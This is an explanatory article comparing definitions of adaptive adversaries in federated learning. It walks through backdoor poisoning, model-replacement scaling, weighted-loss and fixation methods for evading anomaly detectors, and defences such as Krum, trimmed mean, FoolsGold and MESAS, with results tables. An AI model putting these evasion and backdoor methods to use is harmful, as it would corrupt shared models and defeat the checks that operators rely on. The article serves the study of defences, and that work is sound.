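# Adaptive adversaries in federated learning: competing definitions and the unsettled size of the threat

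## Federated learning, poisoning and the Byzantine attacker

In federated learning, many participants train one shared model without pooling their data. An "adaptive" adversary is roughly a hostile participant that fits its attack to the defence, but papers define the term in several ways, so readers cannot directly compare their claims about how dangerous such attackers are.

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning, which was designed at Google with phones and tablets in mind. These devices hold text and photographs that would make good training data but are often too private or too large to copy to a data centre. The participants, or clients, therefore train the model locally and send only the resulting changes to a coordinating server. Google uses the method in its Gboard keyboard, and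 Apple has used it for its own keyboard and for "Hey Siri". Hostile clients are hard to catch because the server cannot inspect the data behind a suspicious contribution.

### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current global model, a long list of numbers $w_t$.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data, usually for a few passes, by taking small steps that reduce the loss (a measure of how wrong the model's answers are).
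3. Client $k$ sends back its update $\Delta_k$, the difference between the model it now has and the model it received.
4. The server combines the updates by a formula, the aggregation rule, and changes the global model accordingly.

McMahan and colleagues' aggregation rule, federated averaging, gives each client a weight in proportion to its data. With $n$ clients in the round, $s_k$ training examples on client $k$ and $S$ examples in total, the new global model is

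$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{s_k}{S}\,\Delta_k .$$

The original formula averages the trained models instead of the updates, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one. A client with 300 of the round's 1,000 examples gets 30% of the weight. A dishonest client could exaggerate its example count $s_k$ to gain influence, so Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, have the server give every update the same weight, $1/n$.

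The harm one hostile client can do depends on the kind of federation. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish cross-silo federations, which typically join 2 to 100 organisations such as hospitals or banks, from cross-device federations, which run over phones or similar devices and may have billions of clients. In a cross-silo federation most clients take part in every round, and a single hostile one could do enormous harm. In a cross-device federation the server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices for a round, and any given phone will probably take part only once in the training of a model. A lone hostile phone may then be insignificant, and it would have no later round in which to change its behaviour. An attacker who controls many phones can still adapt between rounds, since some of those phones may be picked in round after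 round. A defence that works on one round's updates depends on the share of hostile clients in that round, which can be higher or lower than their share of the population because the server draws a new sample each time.

The data differ between federations too. Client datasets are IID (independent and identically distributed) if they look like random draws from one common pool of examples. They are non-IID if their distributions differ, as on real phones, where each dataset reflects one person's habits. Krauß and Dmitrienko note that in the usual non-IID test, each client has an uneven mix of classes, but the mix is similar from client to client. They consider it more realistic for the mixes to differ across clients as well, so that one client may have no examples of a class that is common elsewhere. This matters for security because an honest client with unusual data can look much like an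 attacker.

### Poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting the global model through the clients' contributions. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training examples, for instance by giving them wrong labels, and then lets the client train as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the training itself or edits the update before the client sends it, for instance by changing the loss function or scaling the update. Because poisoned data also alter the update, Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. They conjecture that model poisoning is strictly stronger, though they knew of no formal proof. An attacker may still be able to poison data on many more clients, because this requires influence only over what a device records, not over the software that trains the model.

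Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A backdoor attack is meant to make the model err in a way the attacker has chosen on inputs with a particular feature, while it behaves normally otherwise. In Avent and colleagues' example, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". Anyone who later puts the mark on a picture of a green car can get the model to call it a bird. The feature can also be a natural one, as when an attacker tries to make the model misread every green car, marked or not.

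Researchers measure two accuracies. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly, and backdoor accuracy is the share of backdoor inputs that it classifies as the attacker wants. An untargeted attack works by lowering main-task accuracy. A backdoor attack has to raise backdoor accuracy while keeping main-task accuracy about the same, and Krauß and Dmitrienko count it as successful once backdoor accuracy in the global model exceeds 60%. A server that monitors only main-task accuracy would not detect such an attack, and it cannot measure backdoor accuracy without knowing the feature that backdoor inputs share. The two aims can overlap, since an attack that spoils the model for everyone except a small group is formally untargeted but looks much like a backdoor.

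### Four defences

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that plain averaging offers no protection against even one client that can send any update it likes. Suppose the server weights $n$ updates equally and the attacker wants the average to be some vector $U$. The attacker sends $nU$ minus the sum of everybody else's updates, the honest contributions cancel, and the average is exactly $U$. The same method works against any weighted sum that gives the attacker's update a nonzero weight.

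Blanchard and colleagues show that two cooperating hostile clients are enough to defeat an obvious repair, which is to pick the single update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. One client sends a vector so far away that it pulls the centre of all the updates towards it, and the other sends that centre. The centre always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks the second client's update.

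Their own rule, Krum, ignores distant updates. If at most $f$ of the $n$ clients in a round are hostile, the server gives each update the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains only the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to update $i$. The server then uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. The rule requires $2f+2<n$, which is a little more than an honest majority. With 20 clients, $f$ can be at most 8, and the server compares each update with its 10 nearest neighbours. A hostile update has at most 7 accomplices, so at least 3 of those neighbours are honest, and it cannot score well without lying fairly near them. If most clients were hostile, they could all send the same vector, score zero and win every round.

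Krum can select a hostile update. Blanchard and colleagues' proof allows for this and bounds how far the selected update can be from the true gradient, the direction in which training should go. An attacker can still push training somewhat off course within that bound.

Krum is also wasteful, since it discards all updates but one. Multi-Krum repeats the selection and averages the updates it picks. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared the rules on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, with 1,000 clients and non-IID data. Krum reached 46.9% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for Multi-Krum and 86.6% for plain averaging. Practitioners therefore tend to prefer Multi-Krum, although it was not proved robust until *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026). *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of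 Momentums* (2022) describes a slightly modified version that tolerates any share of hostile clients below one half.

In trimmed mean, the server sorts the clients' values for each coordinate of the update, drops the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$, and averages the rest. With ten clients and $\beta=0.2$, it drops the two highest and the two lowest values and averages the other six. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, require $\beta$ to be at least the hostile share and less than one half, so this rule also assumes an honest majority. Then any hostile value that survives the trimming lies between two honest ones. However, the server has to guess the hostile share in advance, and guessing too high loosens the guarantee.

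Norm bounding limits the size of an update and leaves its direction alone. The norm $\lVert\Delta_k\rVert$ is the length of the update as a vector. If it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the server shrinks the update to length $\tau$:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right).$$

Under norm bounding, the server scales down any update whose norm exceeds a threshold $\tau$, then averages the updates. The rule does not assume that most clients are honest. With equal weights, $f$ hostile clients out of $n$ can together shift the average by at most $f\tau/n$ in a round, though they can push in the same direction every time. Choosing $\tau$ is difficult. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) explains, for a variant without a central server, that a large threshold hardly restrains the attacker, while a small one lowers the model's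 accuracy because it also shrinks honest updates. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found that norm bounding considerably limited the backdoor attacks known at the time, but adds that an attacker who knows it can act in several rounds might have better strategies under such a bound.

With filtering, the server tries to identify hostile clients and exclude their updates. It computes one or more detection measures for each update, such as its distance from the global model, and drops the updates whose values stand out from the others or cross a threshold. Krauß and Dmitrienko favour this approach because it leaves honest updates intact, whereas robust aggregation rules and norm bounding tend to reduce accuracy somewhat. Filtering generally relies on the assumption that more than half of the clients in each round are honest, since otherwise the honest updates could be the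 ones that stand out. An attacker who knows the measure can craft an update with an ordinary value, and the server may exclude an honest client whose data is unusual.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022) showed that existing robust aggregation rules can fail to converge when clients' data differ, even if no client is hostile. Part of the accuracy loss in a non-IID test may therefore come from the defence rather than the attack, and a test needs a run without any attacker to separate the two effects.

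### "Byzantine" in proofs and in tests

Much of this work describes the attacker as Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a machine that may behave in any way, whether from malice or a fault. Machine learning researchers usually assume that the attacker also knows a good deal. Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule, see all other clients' updates and can work together. In their formal definition, the hostile updates are arbitrary random vectors, "possibly dependent on" the honest ones.

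That phrase already allows for adaptation. An attacker who may use the honest updates and the server's formula can work out which vector does the most harm under that formula, and a proof of robustness has to hold for that vector too. The two attacks in Blanchard and colleagues' argument are adaptive in this plain sense, though they were described without the word. The client that cancels the honest contributions has to compute its update from them, and the accomplice that sends the centre exploits one particular selection rule.

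Yin and colleagues similarly assume that hostile machines may send arbitrary messages, have complete knowledge of the system and collude. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, 2017) also allows the set of hostile machines to change over time. In theory, then, the term "adaptive Byzantine attacker" is nearly redundant. A proof about Byzantine clients, whether its guarantee is strong or weak, covers those that adapt as long as its other assumptions hold, such as the limit on their number.

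Experiments can't test every possible attack, so researchers have to choose what the hostile clients send, and they have often chosen a fixed recipe. In a Gaussian noise attack, the client sends random numbers instead of an update. In a sign-flipping attack, it trains honestly and then reverses the direction of its update. In a label-flipping attack, it trains on wrong labels. These attacks are static in the sense that they don't depend on the defence.

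Yin and colleagues' paper contains both the theory and such a test. In their first experiment, they divided the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at random among 40 machines and made two of the machines (5%) hostile. They replaced every label $y$ on those two with $9-y$, so that a 0 became a 9, and then let the machines compute their gradients normally. With plain averaging, a simple classifier reached 88.0% accuracy without the attack and 76.8% with it. Under the same attack, trimmed mean reached 86.9%, and a related rule that takes the median of each coordinate reached 87.2%.

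The paper concludes that the two operations "can indeed defend against Byzantine failures". This is a fair summary of its theorems, under their conditions, but the experiment supports a much narrower claim. The two hostile machines used a fixed attack that ignored the aggregation rule, the data were IID, and the server trimmed exactly the hostile share. The drop to 76.8% shows that a static attack can hurt an undefended system. The experiment did not test how much damage two machines could do to trimmed mean with updates designed against it.

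Fixed attack recipes may also be unusually easy for these defences to handle. In a model with many parameters, strong random noise puts an update far from all the others, and Krum is designed to reject such outliers. A sign-flipped update has an ordinary length, so norm bounding treats it like any other update. But where honest updates largely agree, it points the opposite way and lies about twice their length away from them. An attacker who had read the defence's description would avoid sending updates that are so easy to distinguish from honest ones.

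The literature has not always distinguished the general definition of a Byzantine attacker from specific attack recipes. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, credits Krum with defending against "Gaussian" and "Omniscient" Byzantine workers. Blanchard and colleagues' definition has no such types, and the same client may send noise in one round and a calculated vector in the next. The term "static Byzantine attacker" therefore fits the attackers simulated in many experiments better than the one defined in the theory. When a paper reports that an adaptive attack is stronger than "Byzantine attacks", the attack has usually outperformed some fixed recipes. It cannot have gone beyond the Byzantine definition by changing what hostile clients send, because the definition already allows them to send anything.

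In Avent and colleagues' list of attacker capabilities, a static adversary must fix the parameters of its attack at the start, while a dynamic one can change them as training progresses. An attack optimised against Krum beforehand and then left unchanged would therefore count as static, even though it takes full account of the defence.

The Byzantine definition probably overstates what most attackers could know. A client in a working federation receives the global model and can examine it in full, but unlike Blanchard and colleagues' attacker, it does not ordinarily see the other clients' updates. It may not know the server's aggregation rule or threshold either. Even so, a competent attacker would do more with the knowledge it has than follow a fixed recipe. Most of the attackers that papers call adaptive fall somewhere between the Byzantine attacker and one that follows a fixed recipe.

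## Evading one detection measure by weighting the training loss

The most common definition of an adaptive attacker, according to Krauß, König and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, goes back to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018). An honest client trains its model to reduce one loss, its error on its own data. The attacker adds a second loss and minimises a weighted sum:

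$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{ano}} .$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the model's error on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, so lowering it raises accuracy on both the main task and the backdoor. $L_{\text{ano}}$ is how abnormal the model is by the server's detection measure, such as its distance from the global model. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and increasing it gives the backdoor more priority over concealment.

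Bagdasaryan and colleagues presented the formula as a way to evade anomaly detection, not as a definition. In their threat model, adapting means that the attacker can change its local training from round to round. Later authors made the formula into a definition. Krauß and Dmitrienko, for instance, use "classical adaptive adversary" for an attacker who writes a loss for the deployed defence and trains with the weighted sum.

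### Model replacement and the 2018 experiment

The attacker has something to hide because the attack relies on very large updates. Poisoned data alone did little in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, since averaging dilutes one client's contribution and later rounds wash it out. Their remedy, model replacement, is to multiply the update until it survives the averaging. In their version of federated averaging, the server adds $\eta/N$ times the sum of the round's updates to the global model $w_t$, where $N$ is the number of clients in the whole federation and $\eta$ is a step size. An attacker who wants the global model to become some backdoored model $\hat w$ sends

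$$\Delta = \frac{N}{\eta}\,(\hat w - w_t),$$

and the multiplication undoes the server's division. The honest updates still add something, but late in training they largely cancel one another out, so the new global model lands close to $\hat w$. Blanchard and colleagues' attack on averaging differs mainly in that their attacker sees the honest updates and subtracts them exactly.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on two tasks. For image classification, they divided CIFAR10's 50,000 training images unevenly among 100 clients, 10 of whom trained in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars with a certain feature (green paint, racing stripes or a striped wall behind them) as birds, and only the attacker's clients had pictures with that feature. For word prediction, they treated 83,293 Reddit users as clients, 100 of whom trained in each round. The attacker wanted the model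 to complete an opening such as "pasta from Astoria is" with a word the attacker had chosen. The scaling factor $N/\eta$ was 100 in both tasks.

A single hostile client, selected in a single round, immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without affecting main-task accuracy. Poisoned data alone did not plant the backdoor in this setting. After the successful attack, the backdoor faded as honest clients kept training, quickly if the attack came early in training and much more slowly if the model was close to convergence.

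The researchers also measured average success over 100 rounds for attackers who controlled a fixed share of all clients. In the image task, model replacement with 1% of clients did as well as data poisoning with 20%. In word prediction, model replacement needed only 0.01% of clients (about 8 users) to reach a mean backdoor accuracy of 50%. Data poisoning needed 2.5% (about 2,000 users) for a similar effect, although the paper's introduction gives the number as 400. Model replacement has a large advantage on either figure, but the size of that advantage is uncertain by a factor of five.

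The server in these runs averaged whatever it received and had no detector, so the headline numbers measure how well scaling works on an undefended system. They are not evidence that the weighted loss evades detection. Scaling also helped less in *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), which multiplied the hostile models' weights by 5 and by 10 and found that attack success rose only slightly while the model's accuracy fell. *DOPA* (2025), a backdoor paper, still uses the same experimental design, simulating 100 clients with 10 per round on CIFAR10.

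### Train-and-scale and constrain-and-scale

A server that can inspect individual updates should easily spot one scaled up a hundredfold. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that servers often can't inspect them, because federated learning may use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined updates. They developed two evasion methods in case future servers found a way to inspect updates without giving up privacy.

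In train-and-scale, the attacker trains on poisoned data without the second loss, then scales the update to the greatest length $S$ that the server accepts, using the factor $\gamma = S/\lVert \hat w - w_t\rVert$. This method is suited to evading detectors that measure only length. In tests against a server that bounded the norm of each update and added random noise to the average, an attacker with 50 of the round's 1,000 clients could still plant some backdoors, but for five of the ten trigger sentences the backdoored model exceeded the bound. Bounds and noise strong enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

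Constrain-and-scale trains with the weighted loss and then scales the result. It is meant for detectors that scaling alone cannot evade. The paper's example is a server that computes the cosine similarity between a submitted model and the previous global model. This similarity depends on the angle between the two models as vectors and ignores their length. The attacker sets $L_{\text{ano}}$ to one minus the similarity. For the "pasta from Astoria is delicious" backdoor, constrain-and-scale achieved higher backdoor accuracy than train-and-scale while keeping the similarity high. This comparison is the paper's direct evidence for the weighted loss, but it covers only one measure and one sentence, and it appears in an appendix on defences that the paper considers undeployable.

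Later papers use the two names inconsistently. Krauß and Dmitrienko follow the original usage, and *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Szeląg, Chin and colleagues, 2025) also calls the weighted loss "constrain-and-scale". Krauß and colleagues reverse the names, so that "train-and-scale" means the weighted loss and "constrain-and-scale" means scaling by distance. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) has a "scaling attack" and a separate "constrain loss" attack, while *CRFL* (2021) calls poisoned training followed by scaling the "model replacement approach". Readers therefore have to check the formula to know whether a defence faced the weighted loss.

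### The adversarial dilemma

A filtering defence can't stop an attacker from adding a second loss, but it can try to make the two losses conflict. Krauß and Dmitrienko call this conflict an adversarial dilemma, in which the attacker must choose between an effective update and an inconspicuous one.

The idea predates its use in federated learning. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied data poisoning against a single, centrally trained model. They observed that the most damaging training examples tended to lie far from the real data, where a very simple outlier detector could find them. So they subtracted a weighted outlier penalty from the attacker's objective, as the $(1-\alpha)$ term does. Increasing the penalty's weight makes the attack harder to detect but less damaging.

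A toy case shows how this works. Suppose that an update is a single number $x$, that the attacker wants $x=10$, and that honest clients sit at $x=2$. If both losses are squared distances, the attacker minimises

$$\alpha (x-10)^2 + (1-\alpha)(x-2)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $x = 2 + 8\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the attacker submits 4.4. A server that accepts values from 1 to 3 rejects this update and would accept it only if $\alpha$ were at most 0.125. An attacker who knows the range can try smaller values of $\alpha$ on its own machine until $x$ falls within it.

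The server's check stops the attack only if the backdoor needs a large enough $x$. If $x=2.5$ is enough, any $\alpha$ between 0.0625 and 0.125 gives an update that passes the check and has a working backdoor, so the attacker faces no dilemma. If the backdoor needs $x=5$, then $\alpha$ must be at least 0.375, and the server rejects every update with a working backdoor.

Real models are less favourable to the defence than this. A detection measure reduces millions of parameters to one number, so a model with the backdoor may have the same value as an ordinary one. The attacker can also choose a backdoor that requires a smaller update. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues changed "pasta from Astoria is delicious" to "pasta from Astoria tastes delicious", the length of the update needed for high backdoor accuracy fell from 53.3 to 26.7.

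The server also cannot narrow the accepted range too far without losing honest clients with unusual data, an objection that Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues raise in *DeepSight* (2022). The 2018 paper tested whether a server could reject models with abnormally low main-task accuracy. In the 100 rounds after the global image model had reached 91% accuracy, 28 of the 100 clients submitted at least one model with an accuracy of 10%, equivalent to random guessing on ten classes. Rejecting all such models would lose a good deal of honest training.

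The dilemma seems fairly easy to escape when the attacker has to evade only one measure. Krauß and colleagues tested the weighted loss with the green-car backdoor and 20 clients, 9 of them hostile. After trying nine values of $\alpha$, they got satisfactory results against a measure based on cosine distance, and the backdoor still took hold in the global model. The 45% malicious share, the largest possible with an honest majority of the 20 clients, helped the attacker. The IID data made evasion harder, because honest updates resembled one another and the range of ordinary values was narrow.

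### The limits of a fixed weight

Krauß and colleagues nonetheless consider the formula a poor standard for testing defences. They propose a replacement, AutoAdapt, which adjusts the pressure to look normal during training. Their first complaint is that $\alpha$ is a fixed number that must be found by hand, and a coarse search can miss the best value. In the toy case, an attacker who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 finds that only 0.1 passes, and settles for $x=2.8$ although the server would have accepted 3.

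The search also takes time. In the paper's measurements, a hostile client needed about 11 seconds for ten passes over its data without adaptation, 25 seconds with the weighted loss, and 229 seconds if it tried all nine values of $\alpha$. AutoAdapt took 15 to 21 seconds. The paper's claimed fifteenfold speed-up comes from comparing the fastest of these runs with the full search, but AutoAdapt is less than twice as fast as a single run with the weighted loss. Four minutes of computing would hardly deter a real attacker. The time saved matters more to researchers who repeat the search across many defences and datasets, and who may otherwise test a defence with a badly chosen $\alpha$ and conclude that the defence is robust.

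Their second point explains why a fixed $\alpha$ is a crude tool. Dividing the weighted loss by $\alpha$ leaves its minimum where it was and gives

$$L_{\text{task}} + \rho\, L_{\text{ano}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} .$$

The classical formula, which uses a single fixed guess for $\rho$, has the form of one step of the penalty method, a standard way to optimise under a constraint. The full method minimises with an initial guess for $\rho$, then raises $\rho$ and minimises again until the solution meets the constraint. In the toy case the minimum is at $x = 2 + 8/(1+\rho)$, so setting $\rho$ to 1, 3 and 7 gives $x = 6$, 4 and 3. The attacker can stop at $\rho = 7$, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.125$.

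Simply raising the weight makes the loss harder to minimize. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, $\rho$ grows without limit, and a tiny change in the measure outweighs everything else in the loss. In a large model, the loss becomes very steep in the directions that affect the measure and stays comparatively flat in those that affect only the backdoor, a problem numerical analysts call ill-conditioning. A training step small enough for the steep directions makes hardly any progress in the flat ones. The toy case doesn't show this because it has only one parameter.

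The last limit is that the usual second loss pulls towards a single point, although a server usually accepts a range of values. At $x=2.5$ the toy attacker would pass inspection but still incur a penalty of 0.25 (before weighting) for not being at 2. Ideally the penalty would apply only outside the accepted range. The formula allows this, since $L_{\text{ano}}$ can be any function, and one of Frederickson and colleagues' penalties was already zero up to a chosen distance and infinite beyond it. But Krauß and colleagues are right that the 2018 paper gives no guidance on this. Range constraints and the rescaling of several losses to a common size both become important once the server uses more than one measure.

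When the attacker has to evade only one measure, these weaknesses mostly mean more effort and some loss of precision. Krauß and Dmitrienko themselves say that the formula works well in that case. However, Krauß and colleagues found that a model that the weighted loss had made inconspicuous in cosine distance stood out more in other measures than one trained with AutoAdapt.

An attacker who fits this definition has to know what the server measures and express it as a loss that training can reduce. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume the attacker knows what is measured, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. Frederickson and colleagues think an attacker can rarely know the exact detector and suggest optimising against a plausible stand-in. Krauß and colleagues used a stand-in to evade FoolsGold, a defence that compares the last layers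 of different clients' updates. They adapted the last layer's distance to the global model, which every client can compute. They concede that a suitable loss can be very hard to construct for some defences.

The attacker needs no feedback from the server. It can train a clean model on its own data to see what values an honest client would produce, and choose $\alpha$ before it sends anything. Other parts of the 2018 attack can use feedback. For example, an attacker that does not know the permitted length may sacrifice one client by sending ever larger updates until the server bans it. Because the weighted loss works without such probing, researchers can disagree about what makes the attack adaptive. For Krauß and Dmitrienko, it is writing a loss for the particular defence. For Szeląg and colleagues, it is tuning $\alpha$ experimentally, though they add that the literature still lacks a concrete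 definition. On either view, an attacker may count as adaptive even if it chooses its loss and $\alpha$ once and never changes them, although it would be a static adversary by the definition in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*.

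## Evading several detection measures at once

A server can check an update's length, its angle and the spread of its parameters, both for the whole model and for each layer. An attacker who has tuned a weighted loss to evade one of these measures may still stand out on another. Krauß and Dmitrienko noted that no earlier work had tested defences against an attacker who adapts to several measures at once, although a real attacker could try this.

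### The strong adaptive adversary

They call such an attacker a strong adaptive adversary. It fully controls several clients and knows the server's code, including the details of the defence. It may use any existing poisoning method, edit its models by hand, scale its updates and bring in extra hardware. The definition therefore sets no limit on computing power, but it requires more than half of the clients in every round to be honest. It makes no assumptions about how the clients' data are distributed.

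Most of this appeared in earlier threat models. The additions are ways to balance several losses and to hide particular parts of the model.

An attacker can extend the classical weighted loss to two measures by adding their losses, but this works badly if the losses differ in size. In Krauß and Dmitrienko's example, the task loss is 10, the loss for one measure is 1 and the loss for another is 0.0001. Training concentrates on the larger losses and hardly reduces the smallest, so the update remains conspicuous in that measure. A loss can be near zero even when the update looks abnormal, because some measures produce small numbers.

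The strong adaptive adversary therefore multiplies each loss by its own factor, which brings it up to the size of the largest:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,(\lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2 + \dots)$$

In the example, $\lambda_1$ is 10 and $\lambda_2$ is 100,000, so all three losses start at 10. With $\alpha = 0.3$, halving the loss that was smallest before scaling now lowers the total by 3.5 instead of 0.000035, which is enough to influence training.

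The attacker computes the factors once, at the start. Krauß and Dmitrienko also tried recomputing them during training, but this gave worse results. They tried an established method for finding good compromises between several objectives too, but it ruined the models' accuracy. Their final choice is fairly crude, because it equalises only the starting values and the attacker still has to choose a fixed $\alpha$ by hand, as in the classical formula.

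Fixation is a method for hiding parts of the model. The attacker trains an honest model on the client's clean data, copies some of its parameters (for instance the whole last layer) into the poisoned model and keeps them fixed during further training, so the backdoor has to form elsewhere. If the last layer was copied, a server that examines only that layer finds parameters from honest training.

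### Six measures and repeated pruning

Krauß and Dmitrienko designed a filtering defence, MESAS (from "Metric-Cascades"), to withstand this attacker. The server computes six measures for each client's model, both for the whole model and for each layer:

- the Euclidean distance to the global model, which is the length of the update;
- the cosine distance to the global model, which depends on the angle between the two models;
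- COUNT, the number of parameters that the client has increased;
- VAR, the variance of the client's parameters;
- MAX, the largest change to any single parameter;
- MIN, the smallest change that is not zero.

The server analyses each measure separately. It takes the median of the clients' values, which it treats as honest because most clients are. It then measures how far each value lies from the median and compares the distances above it with those below. Without an attack, the two sets of distances should be similar. Three statistical tests check whether they have the same mean, variance and distribution, and a further rule flags values more than three standard deviations out. If any result is significant, the server sorts the values into two clusters and marks the updates in the smaller one as malicious. After checking all the measures, it removes the marked updates and repeats the process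 on the rest until no test is significant. The repetition helps when hostile clients use different attacks in the same round.

Suppose eleven honest updates have the values 1.5, 1.6 and so on up to 2.5 on some measure, and nine hostile updates all have the value 4. The median is 2.45. The ten values below it are 0.5 away on average, and the ten above it are 1.4 away. If the tests detect this imbalance, clustering separates the nine from the eleven and the server drops the nine. The remaining values are symmetric, so the pruning stops.

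The measures are meant to sharpen the adversarial dilemma, because correcting one tends to disturb another. An attacker who rescales an update to a normal length also changes the angle between its model and the global one. Correcting the angle can leave an unusual number of increased parameters, which shows up in COUNT. A backdoor that leaves length, angle and COUNT unchanged may still alter VAR, and an attacker who disguises VAR with a few extreme parameters produces an abnormal MAX or MIN. Krauß and Dmitrienko illustrate these tendencies with drawings of two-parameter models. The tendencies do not prove that a poisoned model must stand out on at least one measure. ResNet-18, the image network in their main tests, has about eleven million parameters in which an attacker could hide a backdoor.

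Three of the measures, COUNT, MAX and MIN, are also awkward to use in a loss. COUNT depends only on whether each parameter went up or down. A tiny change to a parameter almost never alters the count, so the gradient is almost always zero and can't guide training. MAX and MIN each depend on one parameter at a time, so a training step can correct that parameter while others become the new outliers. An attacker can instead remove outliers by clipping the parameters after training.

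COUNT is harder to evade, but the argument for it is weaker than it looks. Researchers in optimisation routinely replace a step function with a smooth approximation, and Krauß and Dmitrienko do not list this among the alternatives they tried. The missing gradient makes COUNT inconvenient for one kind of attacker, but it does not show that a working backdoor must produce an abnormal COUNT.

The tests also need a significance level, the false-alarm rate the server tolerates in each test. Krauß and Dmitrienko set it to 0.0001 for IID data, to 0.001 when each client has an uneven but similar mix of classes, and to 0.03 when the mixes differ across clients. They call choosing this level the major limitation of MESAS. A server that cannot see its clients' data would have to guess which setting applies.

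The loosest significance level can also cause false alarms. Krauß and colleagues count seven layers in ResNet-18. Six measures on the whole model and on each layer would give 48 sets of values, and three tests on each set would make 144 tests. At a level of 0.03, about four of these would be significant by chance in a round without an attacker.

### Failure before adaptation and failure because of it

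Krauß and Dmitrienko compared MESAS with other defences in a federation of 20 clients, all taking part in every round. Nine were hostile, the most that the majority assumption allows. Each client had 2,560 CIFAR-10 pictures, 256 from each class. After 50 honest rounds, the global model had a main-task accuracy of 63.0%. The hostile clients then put a small coloured square in the corner of a tenth of their pictures and gave them the label they wanted the model to learn. The researchers measured the global model after one round of this attack.

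The figures for this default scenario are best read as the effect of poisoning alone, although it is not obvious whether the scenario includes adaptation. In the description of the set-up, the attacker uses the strategies of the strong adaptive adversary. However, a later table repeats the same figures under the heading "without adaptive adversary", with a footnote stating that the results exclude adaptation. In the discussion, too, the attacker turns to adaptation because the default attack is too weak.

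The table below shows their results for the global model's backdoor accuracy, in percent. The column headings give the percentage of pictures that each hostile client poisoned.

| Defence | Default (10%) | More poison (30%) | 30%, last layer replaced | 10%, Euclidean distance adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 42.9 | 62.0 | 63.5 | 83.7 |
| Krum | 83.5 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 89.9 |
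| Multi-Krum | 83.1 | 92.7 | 93.8 | 95.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.1 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 85.8 |
| Norm bounding | 42.8 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 83.7 |
| FoolsGold | 1.9 | 1.9 | 63.5 | 1.9 |
| FLTrust | 23.1 | 49.7 | 45.5 | 74.7 |
| MESAS | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Krum fails in the first column, with a backdoor accuracy of 83.5%, before the attacker has adapted. It uses a single update, and in this round it happened to choose a poisoned one. Krauß and Dmitrienko call this a coincidence, since the hostile and honest updates had similar Krum scores and slight changes could have reversed the choice. When the attackers only scaled their updates to an ordinary length, Krum chose an honest update and backdoor accuracy was 4.0%. When they also adapted the Euclidean distance, backdoor accuracy was 87.9%. This increase is better evidence against Krum than the 83.5%, because it resulted from the adaptation.

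However, adapting the distance lowered main-task accuracy under plain averaging from 63.8% to 49.2%, a drop that a server with even a small test set would detect in one round. The adapted attack was also much stronger on an undefended server, where backdoor accuracy rose from 42.9% to 83.7%. Some of the high figures in the last column therefore reflect a stronger attack rather than successful evasion.

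Backdoor accuracy under trimmed mean and norm bounding stays within about two points of the undefended server's in every column. Neither defense protected against this backdoor, so the attackers did not need to evade them. Backdoor accuracy under trimmed mean passes 60% in the second column only because the attackers poisoned more data.

FoolsGold, which compares the last layers of the clients' updates, is the clearest case of a defence failing because attackers adapted to it. It removed the backdoor in the default scenario, and tripling the poisoned data made no difference. But when the attackers also replaced their last layers with honestly trained ones, backdoor accuracy rose from 1.9% to 63.5%, the same as without a defence.

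That jump has two causes. In a further run, the attackers replaced the last layer but poisoned only 10% of their pictures. FoolsGold again did no better than plain averaging, but backdoor accuracy was 42.2% with either method, below the 60% threshold for a successful attack. Fixation disabled the defence, and the extra poisoned data pushed the attack past the threshold.

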